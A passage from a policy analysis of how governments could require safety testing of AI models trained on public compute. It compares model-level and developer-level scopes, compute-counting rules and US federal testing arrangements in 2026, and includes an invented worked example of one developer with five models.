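How to count the computing is open to dispute. For example, a developer may use one model to write training examples for the next, and a rule has to specify whether the computing used to produce those examples counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to choose whichever answer keeps a model just below the threshold. Officials would then have to audit training records, which would take up their time and the companies' without making anyone safer.

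They also consider a rule that applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability. This would avoid the problems of counting, but it would discourage developers from looking for such abilities, since finding one would bring new duties. The same objection applies to a testing condition with a danger threshold. A company that screens its own models, as laboratories do under the biosafety policies, could run weak tests to keep the results low. Government testers could reduce the problem by checking a sample of the models the company had ruled out, but only if the company had to list them.

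The last part of the argument concerns dangers that no test of a single model would find. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples:

- A foreign government steals a powerful training method that the developer failed to guard, and uses it to build models of its own.
- An employee the company did not vet properly sabotages its safety systems.
- A developer runs hundreds of small models together, and the group can do things that none of them can do alone.
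- One model is a highly capable agent but knows nothing secret about biological weapons, while a weaker model from the same company does. Together they are more dangerous than either is separately.

A developer-level testing condition would help with the last two examples, because testers could ask for several models at once. It would do little about theft or sabotage, because addressing those requires inspecting a company's security and staff procedures. Danger can also arise before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if a model develops dangerous properties, it is likely to do so during training.

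### The proposed spending trigger

The sample law in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper applies to a "covered frontier developer", meaning a person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work to train advanced models on broad data so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A company that spends $2 billion a year on face-recognition software would probably be outside the definition.

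The $1 billion figure is only an example. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine a spending test with a model threshold. One hybrid would regulate the whole developer once it had trained a single model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53, which became law less than three months later, identifies developers in a way similar to the hybrid, but most of its duties concern frontier models.

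The sample wording does not define affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that a group could split its research spending among several companies to keep each below $1 billion. They answer that American law can already deal with this. Courts can disregard a company's separate legal identity in cases of abuse, labour law can treat several firms as one employer, and banking law looks at common control. They also expect evasion to be obvious, because only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

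This confidence is more justified for a law aimed at the largest developers than for a condition on grants, because hundreds of companies may apply for public compute and officials will not recognise every subsidiary. Some of the doctrines also require a lawsuit. A grant agreement can instead define affiliates by control, as SB 53 does, and require the applicant to list them.

### What a company trigger misses

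*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* defends the use of training operations, describing them as easy to measure and verify, and more closely related to performance than a model's size or the amount of its training data. Developers can estimate the number before training, so they know early whether a rule will apply. The paper also reports that training compute is often considered difficult to manipulate, which conflicts with Ball and Ramakrishnan's prediction of gaming. The sources disagree partly because counting was simpler when pretraining used almost all of the computing, and has become harder as post-training has grown.

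The same paper acknowledges that a compute threshold is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for danger. A spending threshold is no more direct a measure of danger, and a company could dispute whether an engineer's salary, or the computing used to serve customers, counts as AI research. However, companies keep audited accounts, and total spending changes more slowly than training methods.

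Small companies with capable models are the most serious gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves, noting that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders will not reach those models. They answer that the biggest developers will still pose distinctive risks, but concede that they have no very good solution for the rest. Legislators made the same concession in SB 53's finding about smaller companies.

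A testing condition for public compute that copied this trigger would exempt almost every recipient. A firm small enough to qualify for Canada's fund, for example, is unlikely to spend $1 billion a year on AI research. A drafter who accepts the argument for covering companies therefore still needs a different way to choose which ones.

Large developers also make many harmless models. A company above the spending threshold may also build a spelling corrector and a photo sorter, and testing them would waste the testers' time. This objection is weaker, because the trigger only determines which companies have duties, and the law can then limit each duty to the models or activities that matter.

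Because of those limits, the rule still has to refer to models. To test whether an AI can break into a simulated network, a government tester needs a particular version of a particular model, with or without its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company-based law must deal with many of the same questions as a model-based one, but they think the questions can be put in a more convenient form. A law could require each developer to disclose at regular intervals whether any of its models had gained major new abilities, instead of defining a "new model". The developer would also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase those abilities substantially, whatever it called the result.

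A testing condition could use this method. The recipient would report at fixed intervals on everything it was training, storing or running, and testers would choose what to examine. Nobody would have to decide whether three weeks of extra training had made a model new. The testers would still need some measure of danger to choose, but a mistake would waste one test rather than cause a legal dispute over whether the model was covered.

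### Federal arrangements in 2026

The federal government has used both approaches since the spring of 2026 but has made neither compulsory. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), focuses on individual models. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

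A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. An agency might still be able to make safety tests a condition of public compute, since a company could develop the model without that compute, but the agency would need legal authority from another source.

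Because the benchmark selects models by hacking ability rather than size, it avoids the problems of counting training operations. But it might miss a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold is also secret, so a company can't tell in advance whether its model will cross it. This is only inconvenient in a voluntary scheme, but a secret threshold in the terms of a grant could conflict with the rule that recipients must know what they are agreeing to, which the Ninth Circuit relied on in *County of King*.

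Agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House presented it at a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the text stayed private, which made smaller laboratories unhappy. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But officials then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

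CAISI, the federal testing centre, makes its agreements with whole companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The work consists of evaluating particular models, however, and NIST's announcement doesn't say that a company must submit all of its models. Officials from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

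A condition that names CAISI as the tester would depend on how well the centre functions. In November 2026 ABC News reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. A company asked to hand over its unreleased models might reasonably want to know who would see the results. The condition could let the company choose between CAISI and another approved tester.

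The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

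The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to several in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

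These are commitments by the whole company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but they are not government testing. The company hires the auditor, and the auditor can confirm that a safety team exists and follows its procedures without ever testing a model for dangerous abilities. The Accord and the CAISI agreements therefore serve different purposes, and a company can have one without the other. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among the five developers in CAISI's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026.

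### What a testing condition would add

A testing condition that covers only models trained on public compute may add little for a developer that already works with CAISI. Suppose Microsoft used a federal supercomputer to train a weather model. The condition would entitle testers to examine a model that hardly interests them, while CAISI could already ask for Microsoft's most capable models under the existing agreement. Even if Microsoft trained a powerful model on the supercomputer, the testers might well have seen it anyway.

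The condition would still make access to that one model harder to withdraw. Voluntary access can stop quickly, as AISI found in September 2026. A company that had promised access in return for computing time would breach its contract by stopping, although the government might be able to recover only the value of the award.

Most of the practical effect would fall on smaller recipients, which are the main commercial users of the British and Canadian programmes and usually have no agreement with government testers. A model-level condition would give many of them their first outside test for dangerous abilities. It would also take up a larger share of their staff time than of Google's. A start-up with 12 engineers might need one of them to spend weeks preparing a model for testers and answering their questions. An unpublished test standard would make this worse, since the start-up could not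 plan for it.

The tests might not find much. Even the largest British award falls far short of SB 53's threshold for a frontier model, so a condition that used this threshold and counted only training on public compute would cover none of the models trained with these awards. With no threshold, testers would spend their time on hundreds of models that pose no serious danger. Screening each model first, based on what it can do and which earlier model it came from, would work better for recipients of this size.

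Developer-level scope would make the most difference for companies between these two groups. Suppose a developer with $300 million in revenue spends $400 million a year on AI research, has privately trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and now wins public computing time for a medical model. It has only the lighter duties under SB 53, Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger doesn't cover it, and it has no agreement with CAISI. A model-level condition would give testers the medical model, while a developer-level one would also give them the larger private model. There may be only a few such companies, but their strongest models are the ones existing arrangements are most likely to miss.

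A developer-level condition need not make the largest companies repeat the same tests. Under SB 53's rules on incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal standard as equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. If it fails to follow that standard, it violates state law. A compute programme could likewise accept a current CAISI agreement as proof of compliance. The developer would not have to arrange more tests, but if it withdrew from the agreement, it would also breach the terms of its award.

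## A worked example: one developer, five models and six scopes

Suppose a developer wins free time on a government supercomputer, trains two models on it and trains two more in its own data centre. An affiliate then modifies one of the models trained on the supercomputer. The developer, its models and their figures are invented.

| Model | How the group made it | Public operations | Private operations |
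|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from start to finish on the supercomputer | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | None |
| B | Pretrained privately, then post-trained on the supercomputer | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| C | Trained privately, partly on A's outputs | None | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| D | Trained privately; the most capable of the five | None | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| E | An affiliate's modified version of A | None, apart from A's | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

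The supercomputer supplies 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in all. On chips like Isambard-AI's, that would take about 21 million GPU hours, or about 15 times the largest award in the UK's open call.

### Which models each scope covers

| Scope | Models covered | Models that depend on the wording or the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of training | A | E, if inherited operations count |
| Any training | A and B | E, if inherited operations count |
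| Lineage | A, B, C and E | None |
| Site | A and B | D, if the developer runs it there |
| Developer | A, B, C and D | None |
| Developer with affiliates | All five | None |

Only the two developer-level scopes are certain to cover D, the strongest model. Site scope covers D only if the developer chooses to run it on the supercomputer.

Majority scope leaves out B because the supercomputer did only 11% of its training. But B might have learned to find security flaws in software during that 11%. The developer could also take A out of majority scope by training it privately for slightly over 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> more operations. This would be expensive, but it is only 4% of the operations D needed.

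If the affiliate has to count the operations that went into A, 20 of every 22 operations behind E were public, or 91%. If it counts only its own work, none were public, and neither the majority scope nor the any-training scope covers E. Either way, A's licence would have to bind the affiliate.

Developer scope misses E as well, because E belongs to a different company. A drafter who chooses developer scope without adding affiliates or lineage would exempt a model that exists almost entirely because of work done on the public machine.

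### What the award frees for private work

The public supplied about 4% of the 7.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations used for the developer's own four models, which seems a small contribution in return for a right to test everything. But if the developer would have trained A and post-trained B anyway, the award frees private capacity for another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, equal to 6% of the operations used to train D.

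Six per cent can be enough computing for a whole stage of development. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that one form of post-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B used only about 1% as much computing as its pretraining. DeepSeek put about 20% of the computing for its R1 model into post-training for reasoning. For D, the freed capacity would cover post-training like Llama's about six times over, or nearly a third of post-training like R1's.

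The amount depends on what the developer would have done without the award:

- If it would have done all the work on A and B anyway, the award frees 6% of D's training.
- If it would have post-trained B but never built A, the award frees 2%.
- If it would have done neither, the award frees nothing.

Officials cannot observe this directly. They can ask applicants, but a programme that favours projects needing public help gives applicants a reason to say that the work would not happen without it. That claim also implies that the award frees no chips. If D was already finished when the award began, any freed chips cannot have helped to train it.

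Substitution is a reason to consider a developer-level duty, but it is a poor formula for choosing which models to test. A rule might require testing for any private model for which the freed capacity equals at least 10% of its training compute. That would cover C, at 30%, but not D, at 6%. The share shrinks as the private model gets larger, so the rule would exempt the developer's strongest model first.

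### When the developer would accept

A duty covers nothing if the developer turns down the award. Suppose the award is worth $6 million to the developer, preparing a model for testers costs it $1 million, and holding back D until the tests are over costs $10 million in lost sales. Nobody is waiting for the other models, so testing them causes no loss of that kind. The developer accepts if

value of the award > (number of models × cost of each test) + cost of delay.

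If the duty covers A and B, the group gains $6 million and spends $2 million, so it accepts and ends up $4 million better off. If the duty covers A to D, the group gains the same $6 million but spends $4 million on tests and loses $10 million through delay. It refuses, because accepting would leave it $8 million worse off. It would still accept lineage scope, because testing A, B, C and E costs $4 million and leaves it $2 million ahead.

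The next table changes one or two figures at a time and gives the developer's gain or loss.

| Change | Duty on A and B | Duty on A to D |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gains $4 million | Loses $8 million |
| The award is worth $1.5 million | Loses $0.5 million | Loses $12.5 million |
| The award is worth $14 million | Gains $12 million | Breaks even |
| The government pays for all tests | Gains $6 million | Loses $4 million |
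| Each test costs $3 million | Breaks even | Loses $16 million |
| Delay costs $2 million | Gains $4 million | Breaks even |
| Tests cause no delay | Gains $4 million | Gains $2 million |
| No delay, but a 1% chance of a leak costing $500 million | Gains $4 million | Loses $3 million |

The developer would refuse the broad duty even if the government paid for the tests, because most of the cost is delay. If the $10 million is the cost of a 30-day wait and builds up evenly, the government would also have to cut the wait to less than six days. Security matters nearly as much. Even with no delay, the developer would refuse if it put the chance of that $500 million leak above 0.4%. The table assumes that only the tests of D create this risk.

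The value of the award is the least certain figure. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 21 million GPU hours would cost about $42 million. The award might be worth only $6 million to a developer that has idle chips and would have to adapt its software to an unfamiliar machine. If the developer's chips were fully booked, the award could be worth close to the full price, and the developer would be $28 million better off even if the testing duty covered models A to D.

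The strength of the substitution argument also depends on whether the developer's own chips are fully booked. If they are, the award frees capacity for D, but if they are idle, it frees nothing the developer needed. The developer is therefore most likely to accept a broad duty when the public is actually helping to pay for D.

Even then, the developer would refuse if delaying D cost it more than $38 million. A one-month delay could cost that much if the company expects D to earn $1 billion a year.

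Refusal is sometimes an acceptable result for the government, which can give the computing time to someone else and loses only the tests of A and B. The more serious problem is that companies with a valuable private model turn the award down, while those without one accept because the broad duty adds little to the narrow one. The programme could then have a developer-level condition but no recipient with a model like D.

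A developer that already gives D to CAISI before release would be an exception. The condition would add no delay, and the developer would pay for at most three more tests, leaving it $3 million better off. But testers would see D even without the condition.

### How existing rules count operations

AI laws and guidelines already contain detailed rules for counting training operations. A drafter could copy one of these sets of rules, although they are meant to identify powerful models, not to trace public support.

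The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the EU's AI Act. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes stricter rules to stop companies from leaving out inconvenient work. The table compares both with SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces.

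| Work | European Commission | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's later training of its own model | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training of another company's open model on which the developer builds | Counts towards the total | Apparently counts | Does not count |
| Training of an earlier model used for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the model was free and open |
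| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Abandoned training runs | Do not count if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned | Count |

These differences matter for C, which is exactly at the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. SB 53 covers models trained with *more* than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so on a plain reading C falls just outside. Suppose A has 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) and generated one trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text for C. Generating that text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in total. The Commission's method adds these operations to C's total, bringing it just above 10<sup>26</sup>. The method Casper and colleagues propose also adds the compute used to train A, for a total of about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

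Casper and colleagues illustrate the gap with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned. If a testing condition used a similarly narrow count, a developer could move most of its effort into an earlier model and report a small figure for the model it wanted to keep from testers.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The legislature removed that part in March 2026 and adopted a definition close to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The original rule would not have covered C, because A is not a frontier model, but it would have covered a cheaper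 copy of D if the computing for that copy cost more than $5 million.

#### The one-third rule

The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as work on the same model. B is therefore one model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer cannot present its public post-training as a separate product. This rule is useful for a testing condition, provided the condition requires new tests as the model changes. Otherwise the developer could submit A once, keep training it privately for years and say that testers had already seen it.

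The Commission has a different rule for a model that someone else modifies. The modifier normally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification used more than a third as many operations as the original training. For A, that threshold would be about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. E used 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a tenth of A's original training, so the affiliate would not become the provider of a new model. If the affiliate was working on the developer's behalf, E would be a later version of A.

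A testing condition that used the one-third rule would exempt many recipients of public compute. The largest award in the UK's open call supplies about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A start-up that used all of them to modify an open model would stay below a third of the original's training compute if that exceeded 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as it probably did for the strongest open models.

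Small modifications can also change a model considerably. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as many operations as the original training. The affiliate used five times that proportion on E. The result is a reason not to assume that E behaves like A, but it does not mean that E is dangerous, because it comes from a single benchmark and a very small model.

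Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest directly measuring how a model's behaviour changes when it is modified. Evaluators would compare the original and modified models' abilities across many tasks, or their answers to the same questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues let policymakers decide how much change makes a model new. For a public compute programme, a short comparison of A and E could show whether E needs the full set of tests.

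Another option is a separate, lower threshold for post-training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, including one that limits training as a whole to 10<sup>24</sup> operations and post-training to 10<sup>23</sup>. B's public stage was a hundred times the post-training limit.

#### Estimates and missing figures

Developers estimate operations in two main ways. One multiplies the chips' total running time by the speed they sustained. The other multiplies parameters by training tokens and then by six. If A has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, the second method gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

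The methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that companies report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

An error of that size could decide whether majority scope covers a model. Suppose the host's records show 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> public operations and the developer reports 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> private ones. The model's training appears to be 55% public. If the true private figure is 30% higher, the public share drops to 48% and the model is no longer covered. Any-training scope avoids the problem, because the host only has to show that some of the model's training ran on its machine.

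Officials also have no independent source for the private figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the compute rules in the EU and the US relied on numbers that companies reported themselves. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared operations and protecting employees who expose false figures. Both could help reveal an understated D, though good training methods can also produce an unusually strong model.

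One of their simplifications, meant to reduce paperwork, would let developers leave out the details of minor techniques that together make up less than 20% of a model's operations. Copying it here would be a mistake because B's entire public stage is 11% of its operations, so the developer could leave out the only part of B's training that brings the model within the condition.

### What the definition has to name

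"Models trained on public compute" is too vague to settle most of these cases. A clearer definition would cover a model if any of the following happened on the supported computers:

- The recipient changed the model's weights there.
- Another model there produced data, scores or feedback that the recipient used to train it.
- The recipient trained weights there that it later copied or merged into the model.

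Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, while learning from that move took about 10<sup>11</sup>. A developer using a similar method could produce all its training examples on a public machine and update the weights on its own hardware. More than 99% of the computation would have run on the public machine, but a definition based only on where the weights were updated would classify the model as private.

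The item would also bring C within any-training scope if A generated its trillion tokens on the supercomputer. Developers often train a reward model, which scores another model's answers and so steers what that model learns. The item could even bring D within scope if the developer ran a reward model on the supercomputer and used its scores to train D. The Commission does not count the operations used to train reward models, so a count based on its rules might not record this public support for D.

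Lineage rules can also cover too many models. To build one version of its Tülu model, the research institute AllenAI had a pool of outside models answer questions and another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, grade the answers. If a rule counted every model whose outputs were used as a parent, Tülu would have many parents. If one of them had used public compute, Tülu might need testing too.

A drafter could limit the rule to outputs that the recipient or its affiliates took directly from a supported model. The Commission makes a similar distinction by not counting the compute used to generate publicly available data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. But a recipient could then avoid the rule by publishing A's outputs and training C on the published copies. Casper and colleagues suggest closing a related gap by counting anything the same developer released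 openly in the six months before work on the new model began. A developer could wait seven months, so a compute programme would do better to set no time limit for a recipient's own releases.

As with Canada's subsidies, the definition should also cover running a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds it reviews attaches a duty to inference. It also lists extra computing during inference as one way for a developer to get frontier abilities from a model below a training threshold. If the developer ran A on the supercomputer with far more computing for each problem, A might become more dangerous without any further training.

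The condition needs to define which companies it covers as carefully as which models. SB 53 defines affiliates by control, which would include the maker of E if the developer owned most of that company, but not an unrelated company that trained a model jointly with the developer. For this reason, Casper and colleagues treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. The Commission also includes work done on a provider's behalf. A condition could name affiliates, partners and contractors.

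A drafter also has to decide how to treat models that another developer first trained. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company like Airbnb might become a frontier developer under SB 53 by fine-tuning the open model Qwen for customer service. Probably not, because the statute requires the company itself to use the threshold amount of computing. Curl would count the operations used to train the original model but limit the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business.

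Curl also hopes that California's Department of Technology will settle such questions, but the department can only recommend changes, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A compute programme can act faster because it can correct the definition before each round of awards.

### Disclosure for every model, tests for the most dangerous

As a middle course, the recipient could list all its models but submit only those above a danger threshold for testing, much as biosafety rules apply extra requirements to hazardous research. EU law already has two similar levels. Providers of general-purpose models must generally keep technical documentation, with exceptions for some open-source models. Only providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

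That threshold would not help much here, since all five models exceed it if E's inherited operations are counted. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10<sup>26</sup>, and think thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At 10<sup>26</sup>, testers would examine D and possibly C, depending on the counting rule.

The EU system also allows exceptions to its threshold in both directions. A provider can present evidence that a model above the threshold is less capable than the most advanced ones, but that evidence cannot rely on safeguards the provider has added. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A testing condition could allow the same exceptions. Testers could then ask to test C if it did unusually well in a short screening test, and skip a large model that only forecasts the weather.

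The list would need to describe models as well as companies. From January 2027, New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement of their names, addresses and certain owners, and to renew it at least every two years. The statement would help officials find the affiliate behind E, but it does not have to list E. According to Cooley, the law exempts colleges engaged in academic research and the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership. A testing duty for the consortium's users would therefore have to come from its terms of access.

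Suppose the list costs the developer $500,000 a year and only D needs testing. Including the delay, the condition costs $11.5 million, still far more than the $6 million award. A danger threshold makes better use of the testers' time. But D is the expensive model to test, so exempting the others hardly changes the developer's decision.

If testers can examine D during its final training and the developer may release it on schedule, the cost falls to $1.5 million and the developer gains $4.5 million, slightly more than under the duty to test A and B. The government would see the model it cares about and would not spend its testers' time on the others. It would give up the power to hold D back, though it could warn the developer of what it found.

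The developer would also accept a delay of up to 13 days if each day costs it a thirtieth of $10 million. This assumes that it trusts the testers. If it doesn't, and counts the 1% chance of a $500 million leak, it would lose $500,000 even without a delay. Letting testers work inside the developer's own data centre, so that D's weights never leave it, might reduce that risk enough for the developer to accept.

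### Duties that widen with the award

A programme could also ask for more from those who receive more. For example, it might add up all awards to a company and its affiliates over two years and apply three levels:

| Total awards | Duty |
|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | List all models; submit publicly trained ones above a danger threshold |
| More than $1 million, up to $10 million | List all models; submit every model within lineage scope |
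| More than $10 million | Submit all models of the developer and its affiliates |

With $6 million, the developer would have to submit A, B, C and E. It would accept because it would gain $2 million. Canada's average award of about C$1.3 million would be near the top of the lowest level, so a small company there would usually have little to do beyond making a list.

Problems arise at the boundaries. An award of exactly $10 million would leave the group with $6 million after paying for four tests. A slightly larger award would also require a test of D and cause a delay costing $10 million, bringing the total cost to $15 million. The group would prefer the smaller award unless the larger one was worth more than $21 million. Developers with a strong private model would therefore tend to ask for exactly $10 million.

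Removing the delay would shrink this gap. Five tests would then cost $5 million, and the group would prefer any award above $11 million to one of $10 million. The programme could also make the top level more gradual by requiring the developer to submit only its most capable private model at first. Because awards are added up across the group, the developer and its affiliate cannot each take $10 million and stay at the middle level.

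The size of the award is a better basis for the levels than the public share of a developer's total computing, because it reflects what the public has given and how much the recipient would lose by refusing. Using the public share would put the heaviest duties on the weakest companies. This developer got 4% of its operations from the public, while a start-up that trains everything on a small award gets 100%. But levels set in dollars need regular revision, because as computing gets cheaper, $10 million will buy more training operations, and a recipient could build a much stronger model without moving up a level.
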